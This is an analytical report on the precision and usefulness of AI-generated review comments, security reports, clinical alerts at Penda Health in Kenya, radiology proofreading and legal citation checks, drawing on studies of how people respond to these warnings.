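Two independent studies of public GitHub code agree on some features of comments that developers act on. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined more than 22,000 comments from automated review tools. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were concise, contained code or came from a review that a developer had triggered manually. Comments from tools that addressed a specific block of changed lines were also more likely to lead to changes. Nearly 88% of the comments came from a single tool that posted its remarks at the end of each file, so developers had to work out which lines it meant. Most of the tools ran on OpenAI models that are now old.

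*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,791 comments, nearly all of them from Copilot, Cursor and Codex. The inclusion of suggested code was the strongest predictor that a comment would be resolved. Developers were less likely to act on long and complex comments.

About 71% of the comments were resolved, compared with 53% at OpenAI. But in this study a comment usually counts as resolved when someone marks the discussion as closed, which a developer can do without changing anything. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work in which 60% to 70% of comments from language models remained unresolved.

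Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions, and the most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developer had made the choice deliberately. More testing could remove some of the incorrect suggestions. To avoid objecting to deliberate choices, a reviewer needs to know the reasons for them, which may not be in the code.

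Neither study shows that shortening a comment makes people act on it. A misspelled variable name takes only a few words to point out and has an obvious fix, while a flaw in how two services exchange data may take paragraphs to explain and weeks to repair. Developers who ask for a review may also be more willing to act on it than those who receive one automatically.

### Why AI review hasn't cleared the backlog

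Even good comments may not reduce reviewers' workload if the number of changes keeps growing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code. Developers who used it were no less likely than others to struggle with the volume of pull requests, and those who had ever used it reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

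AI review probably didn't cause the extra difficulty. The interviews suggest that developers with the most to review were more likely to turn to AI for help. Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%).

A review backlog can grow even when each review takes less time, if developers open more pull requests. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, half of whom said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools. A 25% increase would cancel out the time saved by a tool that made each review 20% shorter. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, but most respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported a higher volume.

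Newman and colleagues also asked developers how often they had particular problems with AI review. The table shows the share who had each problem at least half the time.

| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The comments missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| Comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
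| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

Reporting more concerns might catch more of the important issues but would probably add to the nitpicking. More than half the developers had seen teams run several passes or use several agents on one pull request, and they ranked this among the more helpful strategies. But interviewees said the extra passes sometimes found the same issues again, much like the second reviews in Song's experiment.

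Some of the developers interviewed described alert fatigue. One said that an early version of the company's review bot was "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". Another had let a review agent post comments automatically until colleagues complained, and now runs it privately and sifts through its findings first. A third described comments that made no sense but sounded so plausible that people changed the code and introduced problems. OpenAI's measure would count those changes as successes.

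The survey covered one company, had a 9% response rate, and relied on developers' own impressions. It can't show whether AI review reduced the number of bugs that reached users.

### Security reports

A missed security flaw can expose many people, so it makes sense to check security reports at a lower level of certainty than reports of ordinary bugs. Suppose finding a real vulnerability is worth 100 hours of a developer's time, and checking a report takes 2 hours. By the display rule, a report is worth checking if it has more than a 2% chance of being right.

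This rule assumes that someone has time to check every report that passes. If a team receives ten reports a day and can check only five, each false report it opens may keep it from reading a real one. The people sending the reports may not notice this, because the team does the checking.

The developers of curl, the data-transfer tool, ran into this problem with their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. They closed it on 1 February 2026 after a flood of invalid AI-generated reports. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, such reports were no longer a problem. The project was confirming about 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, up from less than 5% before the closure, and more of the others described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025.

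Better reports didn't reduce the workload, because a correct report has to be fixed as well as checked. Stenberg writes in *Daniel's week* (2026) that the project received about ten new reports a day for several days in October. It then began to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help. Many new reports depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The project also lowered its limit on each contributor's open pull requests to two, which forces people to choose what to send.

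In November, the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

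Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem in the code, a precision of 91%, but only five identified a vulnerability, a precision of 11%. The second figure is low partly because curl's developers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Still, the service could have made its reports much more accurate, without dropping any, by calling most of the findings bugs. Developers could then have dealt with the five vulnerabilities first.

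The reports were also very long, even for simple problems. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg describes AI-assisted reports to curl in general as "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

OpenAI has tried to reduce exaggerated severity and false alarms in Codex Security, its tool for finding security flaws. The tool first describes what a program does and where someone might attack it, then uses this description to rank its findings. Where possible, it tests a suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system before reporting it. OpenAI says that during a customer trial it cut the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90% and the false-positive rate by more than 50%. In one case, noise fell by 84%.

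A customer can't judge how reliable the tool is from these percentages without the starting rates. A 50% reduction could mean that the share of false findings fell from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%. OpenAI also reports 792 critical findings in a month from more than 1.2 million code changes. Critical findings were rare, at fewer than one per thousand changes, but the count doesn't show how many were real or how many serious flaws the tool missed.

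### Which changes to attack and which comments to withhold

An adversarial pass is most useful when a mistake could do serious damage and ordinary tests might not catch it. In Kerner's article, CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, recommends human review for changes to payments, access permissions, database structure and interfaces that other teams depend on. These are also good candidates for an adversarial pass, as is code that deletes data or processes files from strangers. A spelling correction in a comment doesn't need one, and neither does a throwaway script that can't damage anything.

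Fixed triggers based on which files a change touches would help select the changes that need closer scrutiny. In the survey that Kerner reports, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes those are. The critic should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the code, although 47% of respondents said their organisations have coding agents review their own work.

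The best time for this pass is before the author asks a colleague to review the change, because the author can then fix real problems without taking up the colleague's time. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers rated reviewing code before submitting it, by hand or with AI, as the most helpful strategy. If an agent wrote the code, it should try to reproduce each reported failure before changing anything, because the report may be false. A test that reproduces a real failure can stay with the code and catch the same mistake if it returns.

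The reviewer should leave out style complaints a formatting tool can fix, failures the tests already report, and objections to design choices the team has already defended. It should also usually leave out bugs that appear only with a combination of settings nobody uses.

If the reviewer suspects an ordinary bug but can't reproduce it, it should usually say nothing. It should report a possible security flaw even if it can't reproduce it, because some serious flaws appear only under rare timing or on particular machines. The report should go to the person responsible for that part of the code, say that the flaw is unconfirmed, and briefly describe what the reviewer tried.

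## Medicine: checking every visit but interrupting few

A clinician may not learn for days whether a treatment worked, and may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong, whereas a code reviewer can often run a program to find out whether it works. An automatic check in medicine therefore has to work mostly from the notes, while the patient is still in the clinic.

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has built such a check into its medical records. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officers' notes and warn them of possible mistakes. Because it checks people's work, it provides better evidence of how people respond to warnings than of how well a model finds faults in another model's advice.

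### From a button to a background check

In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to ask for help by pressing a button and choosing one of four kinds of feedback (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report that clinicians used the tool in 47% of visits between July and September 2024. Doctors who reviewed 1,469 of those visits found that the advice changed nothing in 62% of them. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful advice.

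Clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice. This may not mean that bad advice was more persuasive, because clinicians could "adopt" some of it by changing nothing. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. Clinicians also lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't suit their clinics, which may have led them to ignore good advice too.

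Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it checks every visit without being asked. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the new design. Whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, GPT-4o reads everything entered so far. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
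- **Yellow** means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An early version also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

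Early tests produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Filling all these gaps would have required much more detailed notes than Penda's clinicians usually wrote. Penda changed the prompt's instructions and examples to set a more lenient threshold, which reduced red alerts that were correct but not worth an interruption. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature, because clinicians need those to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

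Another problem came from the software around the model. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, the software treated the click that acknowledged the alert as a sign that the notes were finished. GPT-4o then checked the half-written notes and could raise another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Penda broke the cycle by no longer letting an acknowledgement start a new check.

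When Penda introduced the new version, GPT-4o's first check of at least one part of the visit was red in about 45% of visits in the group with the tool. That share fell to 35% over 11 weeks, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians without the tool. The difference suggests that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some problems before it raised them.

### What "left in red" records

Penda measured how clinicians responded to its alerts by counting visits "left in red", in which the last check of at least one part was red. If a clinician responds to a red alert by changing the prescription, GPT-4o checks again and will probably return yellow or green. If the clinician changes nothing, the visit is left in red.

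The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, which showed how often their visits would have ended in red. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. It later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

A visit can stay red because the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it or had a good reason to disagree. The measure therefore shares some weaknesses with an override rate. It can also improve without any change in care if the clinician clears the alert by adding a missing detail to the notes.

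Doctors who rated the notes without knowing the colours found more errors in visits whose last check was red. The table gives the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error, by the colour of the last check. It includes visits in which the clinician couldn't see the colours.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
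| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about everything except tests. But a third of the treatments with a green result had an error, so a clinician who took green as approval would often have been wrong. The doctors' ratings were also an imperfect standard, since two doctors rating the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether there was an error.

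### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. The researchers reported 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its 18 authors and selected the 108 doctors who rated a sample of the visits. The doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool.

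From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They made about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that treatment errors remained common, though they fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

In February, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, small enough to be chance. Penda made the tool faster and more reliable that month and kept adjusting its prompts. In March it began coaching clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with other people's. Several things changed at about the same time, so the study can't show which made the difference.

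The doctors judged the care from the notes alone. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from fuller records rather than better care. Their visits also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for clinicians without it.

The study did not show that patients recovered better with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

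Two deaths show how much can depend on whether anyone sees an alert. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which GPT-4o raised several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. The software did not yet display red alerts reliably, so the clinician may never have seen them. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to the tool. GPT-4o raised red alerts during that visit too, but nobody could see them. Penda's reviewers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

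### The 2026 trial: did patients do better?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the tool helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

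The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted, without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

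The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, the group with the tool had 1,088 patients and the group without it had 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the group with the tool saw more of its patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

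In an invented example, the tool reduces failures by a quarter at each of two clinics, but most of the patients seen with the tool attend Clinic A, where failures are more common.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

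The adjusted figure is the better estimate for this reason, but it rests on only 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 clinicians. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than 14 separate successes would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report on the trial published by Michigan Public, describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures". It adds that the decrease was not statistically significant and that the trial left the question of patient benefit unanswered. Slightly more treatments failed in the group with the tool, though the report would still lead a reader to assume that fewer did. The 23% is an adjusted estimate of the change in the odds of failure.

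The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

As in the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. The expert panel was also more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, but the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, compared with a model cost of 4 cents, although the researchers had not planned the analysis that found this saving.

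### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. It rated 918 (92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases and followed it fully in 195. Even if all of those decisions were unjustified, clinicians must have partly followed the advice in at least 289 of the 716. The panel evidently often thought a partial response wasn't enough, so counting every partial response as a success would overstate how well the alerts worked.

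A rating of "safe and appropriate" does not measure precision, so clinicians' failure to follow more of this advice is not evidence that people ignore precise alerts. Advice to ask another question about a cough, for example, may be safe even if the clinician has made no mistake. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told NPR that its recommendations were helpful about half the time but seldom wrong. A clinician who finds half the recommendations unhelpful has some reason to skim the next one, even if nearly all are correct.

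Penda's experience in early 2025 is stronger evidence that people can ignore good alerts. Its staff reviewed the red alerts after the first month and found them generally high quality, yet clinicians with the tool were leaving almost as many visits in red as those without it. The rate fell after Penda improved the software and began coaching. Some clinicians had been writing notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even a perfect alert would have arrived too late. Penda taught them to write the notes during the visit.

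Precision may still matter. Clinicians in the trial at least partly followed 77% of the advice, whereas hospital doctors override most rule-based drug alerts. The figures aren't directly comparable, because override rates don't count partial responses and the settings are very different. The trial also didn't vary the quality of the alerts, so it can't show how clinicians would have responded to worse ones. Accurate alerts probably help only if they are also important, arrive in time and recommend something the clinician can do.

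### Proofreading when errors are rare

AI Consult had plenty of errors to find, an advantage that many checks lack. When doctors find treatment errors in about half of all visits, even a mediocre critic will often be right. Radiology reports are much harder to check in this respect because few contain errors.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who are not the Kim and colleagues mentioned earlier, tested language models as proofreaders in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*. They used 1,000 real reports on X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans, with no planted errors. The models read only the text, not the images, and looked for mistakes such as a finding placed on the left in one sentence and on the right in another.

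The researchers compared three designs. In the simplest, OpenAI's o3 had to find errors in the whole report and rule out false alarms in a single step. In the second, a much cheaper model first removed headers and other material that o3 might mistake for findings. The third kept this clean-up but used one o3 prompt to list possible errors and another to re-examine them.

| Design | Reports flagged | Real errors | False alarms | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
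|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 191 | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Clean-up, then one step | 164 | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Clean-up, detection, verification | 88 | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

The third design more than halved the false alarms without finding fewer errors. For example, it no longer flagged a supposed contradiction between "no masses" in the pelvis and cancer in the pelvic bones, which radiologists describe separately. It was also the cheapest design, because the clean-up shortened the text and o3 verified only the reports with a possible error.

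Most of the savings came from people's time. The researchers estimate that a minute of a radiologist's time costs $4.74. If each flagged report took one minute to review, the total cost per real error would be about $76 with the simplest design and $30 with the third. The actual saving may be smaller, because most of the remaining false alarms may take longer to dismiss than a mix-up over a date. They involved different wordings with the same clinical meaning, or contradictions that the text didn't support.

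Even the best design was wrong in five out of six reports it flagged. If the 14 errors it found were the only ones, its false-alarm rate was 7.5%. For half of its flags to be right, that rate would have had to be about 1.4%. Under the display rule, spending six minutes of checking to find each real error could be worthwhile if the error might lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body, but not if it has no effect on care. The researchers consider the number of alerts too high for a busy clinic.

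The precision figures are probably a little low, because the reviewers counted as false alarms any typing mistakes and anything they couldn't confirm without the images. They read only the reports that a model had flagged, so the study can't show how many errors all three designs missed. The third design had precisions of 13% and 11% on two smaller sets of chest X-ray reports, but each set had only two confirmed errors.

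The result also depended on the model. When the researchers replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini, precision fell to 8.1%, about the same as without the separate verification step. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that splitting the work into stages will be enough.

### Checking a model's own medical advice

In the radiology study's verification step, o3 re-examined objections it had raised itself. The results show that a model can reject some of its own false alarms when that is its only task. But human radiologists wrote the reports, so the study doesn't show how well o3 would find errors in another model's advice. Wu and colleagues tested that more directly by having models revise medical advice, and found that the benefit depended on which models took part.

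Flags on a good chatbot's medical answers would have the same problem as flags on radiology reports, because few of the answers contain severe errors. If a critic had 80% recall and the radiology system's false-alarm rate of 7.5%, only about 24% of its flags on the best system in Wu and colleagues' main comparison would be right. Most of the flags a doctor read would therefore be false alarms, unless the system looked up the disputed facts before showing a flag.

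Like the trial in Kenya, a trial of such flags would be limited by how rare bad outcomes are. If it measured only patients' health, it would need a very large number of patients. Researchers could get results sooner by giving doctors chatbot answers with known errors and counting how many the doctors correct with and without flags. They should also include correct answers with mistaken flags, to find out how often a flag persuades a doctor to change a safe plan.

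### Filtering the alerts hospitals already have

The staged design could also apply to the rule-based drug alerts that doctors often override. The existing software would act as the detector, and a language model would read the patient's record before the doctor saw the alert. It might find, for instance, that the patient has taken the two flagged drugs together for years without trouble, which a simple interaction rule doesn't take into account.

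The radiology results suggest that a filter like this might help but wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are worth acting on, and the model removes half of the other 900 without losing any of those 100. Doctors would see 550 alerts instead of 1,000, but only 18% of them would be worth acting on, up from 10%.

The filter could also hide an alert that would have prevented serious harm, and the doctor wouldn't know. A hospital could test for this by first running the filter silently, as AI Consult ran for clinicians who didn't have the tool. Doctors would still see every alert, while pharmacists reviewed a sample of those the model would have hidden. The sample would need to include many of the most severe alerts, because hiding even a few of those could outweigh the time saved on the rest.

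## Law and finance: checks that can be looked up and alerts that must be judged

Clinicians often have to judge whether a warning is right. Some errors in law and finance are much easier to check, because a reader can look up a court case or recalculate a percentage. Other errors in the same documents are as hard to judge as a treatment plan.

### Three ways a legal citation can go wrong

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, usually by case name and the volume and page where the decision appears, as in "*Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338". A language model that drafts a legal document can invent a case. It can also cite a real case that doesn't support the claim, or one that supports the claim but is no longer good law or doesn't apply in the court that will read the document.

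| Error | What a check requires | Can software check every citation? |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A lookup in a database of decisions | Yes, at little cost |
| The case doesn't support the claim | Reading the decision alongside the claim | Software can screen, but a lawyer has to read the case |
| The case is out of date or from the wrong jurisdiction | A record of how later courts treated it, and knowledge of which law applies | Only partly |

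*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool from the non-profit Free Law Project. Developers can use it to check every citation in a document against more than 18 million in CourtListener, the project's database. The tool shows whether a case exists but not whether it supports the claim. Lawyers use a citator, which usually comes with a paid subscription, to find out whether later courts have overturned a case.

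Even a citator can't show whether an old decision applies to a new dispute. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation is reliable only if the authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. A California decision on tenants' rights may be of little use to a tenant in Texas, even if it is real, current and accurately described.

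A lookup can also raise false alarms, because no free database is complete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI citation checkers on material that included 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener's lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of these as errors, while GPT-5 reported 25.0%, partly because it searched elsewhere before deciding. When a lookup fails, a system should search again, and if it still finds nothing, it should flag the citation as "not found in these databases" instead of "fake".

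### Court filings with invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors, mostly fake citations. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

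The quarterly count of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the recent decline may disappear as he finds more decisions from those months. The 2026 cases still total 1,390, well over half of all the cases in the database.

The true number of filings with fake citations is probably much higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fakes go unnoticed, that judges don't mention every fake they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. But the courts handle so many cases that Charlotin himself doesn't consider fake citations a major problem.

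The database also records errors other than invented cases. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) counts 933 matters, out of the 2,203 it held in October, in which someone cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support. Outdated law appears far less often. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives July figures of about 1,500 cases with invented law and about 45 with outdated advice or repealed laws. Outdated citations may be rare, but judges may also overlook them more often because the cited law once existed.

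### Asking a model to check its own citations

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. The model was checking its own answer with no record of the case to consult, which is called intrinsic self-critique.

Lawyers have continued to rely on similar checks. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he never checked the citations himself. Looking up 60 citations would have been tedious but not difficult.

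The lawyer kept filing false citations after the court challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She didn't object to AI in legal work, but held that submitting cases he hadn't read was enough to break the rules.

A model can also make a bad citation harder to spot while appearing to correct it. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000.

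*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief. A checker that compares quotations with the original decision would have nothing to compare.

Human review doesn't always catch AI-generated errors. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, apologised to a bankruptcy court for a motion that contained them. In its letter, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), the firm admitted that staff hadn't followed its AI policy and that its separate review of citations had missed the errors. Opposing lawyers found them. An automatic lookup wouldn't have depended on anyone remembering the policy, although it might have missed misquotations and mistakes about what a case decided.

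Lawyers also remain responsible when they delegate the check. In a Pennsylvania case, a lawyer who had already been sanctioned for citing made-up cases argued that the judge's order on AI didn't clearly require "human verification only". The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) quotes the judge's reply that every filer must verify a document before submitting it.

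### How often legal research tools are wrong

Legal research tools should make fewer mistakes than a general chatbot because they retrieve real documents before answering. A Stanford study that first appeared in 2024 tested this claim on commercial tools, including some that their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. According to Demir, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. An earlier study had found rates of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The products have since changed, so these figures are out of date, but retrieval alone hasn't removed the risk. In October 2026 a US court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

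Liu and colleagues measured invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT, using 92 requests for legal documents. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the volume and page, but not if a real case failed to support the claim.

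Even a low error rate per citation adds up over a whole document. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case if 1.23% of citations were invented, and a 74% chance if 6.57% were. Newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which makes checking more work.

Later models may have improved again. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, in which the newest models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and court decisions may be harder to cite correctly than academic papers, but the result fits the falling count in Charlotin's database.

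As invented cases become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that are harder to catch. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside, which a lookup would still find because they are real cases.

### When none of the available cases fits

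When none of the real cases a research tool finds supports the lawyer's point, the tool should report that it found no supporting case, but most models choose the nearest one instead. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case. The model had to pick the cited case's holding (the legal point the court decided) from a list or choose "none". In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

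Six general language models wrongly chose a holding in those passages, at rates from 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o mini). Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 81%. Most were small, inexpensive models, and they ran with little reasoning, so models might do better with stronger settings.

Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious of them, Jev, wrongly chose a holding in only 30% of those passages, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the correct holding was on the list, compared with 4% for Gemini.

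That difference matters more when good authority is usually available. If only 5% of questions had no correct holding on the list, about 44% of Gemini's "none" answers would be right, compared with 12% of Jev's. A lawyer who saw each of Jev's "none" answers as a flag would soon find that most were false alarms.

Combining models worked better. When the system accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%. The share of passages sent for review even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 passages, the second model prevented 90 wrong citations and added 97 unnecessary reviews. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, which it almost certainly is in a court filing. In real research, the correct authority may be missing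 less often than in Demir's test, and the same number of reviews would then prevent fewer errors.

### Citation checkers and their false alarms

Liu and colleagues also tested how well models find errors in legal writing. They took excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted mistakes in half of them by changing, for example, a case name, a quotation or the meaning of a decision. They added 300 statements about court decisions that language models had written. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

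| Checker | Errors found | Reports that were right | False reports per 100 errors in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 58.2% | 36.9% | 100 |
| GPT-5, with search | 84.4% | 40.8% | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 43.5% | 25.3% | 128 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 66.9% | 16.9% | 329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with search | 62.8% | 76.1% | 20 |

Search helped GPT-5 find many more errors with few additional false reports. It also helped Gemini find more, but Gemini's false reports more than doubled, so access to evidence doesn't guarantee better error checking. Claude missed more errors than GPT-5 did with search, but made about one-sixth as many false reports. The systems used different software to plan their searches, so the results don't isolate the effect of the model.

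About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error, far more than in a good lawyer's brief. If only 6.57% of citations were wrong, as in the GPT-5.1 drafts, and false reports per correct citation stayed the same, precision would fall to about 41% for Claude and 13% for GPT-5 with search. A law clerk could still use either model's reports to choose what to read first, but shouldn't treat a report as proof of an error.

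Results also depended on the type of error. GPT-5 with search found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Many free copies of court opinions don't include the official page numbers, so better reasoning can't solve that problem. The model also sometimes ran out of its 30 permitted steps before it had checked every citation, even though the excerpts were short. A real brief can contain hundreds of citations.

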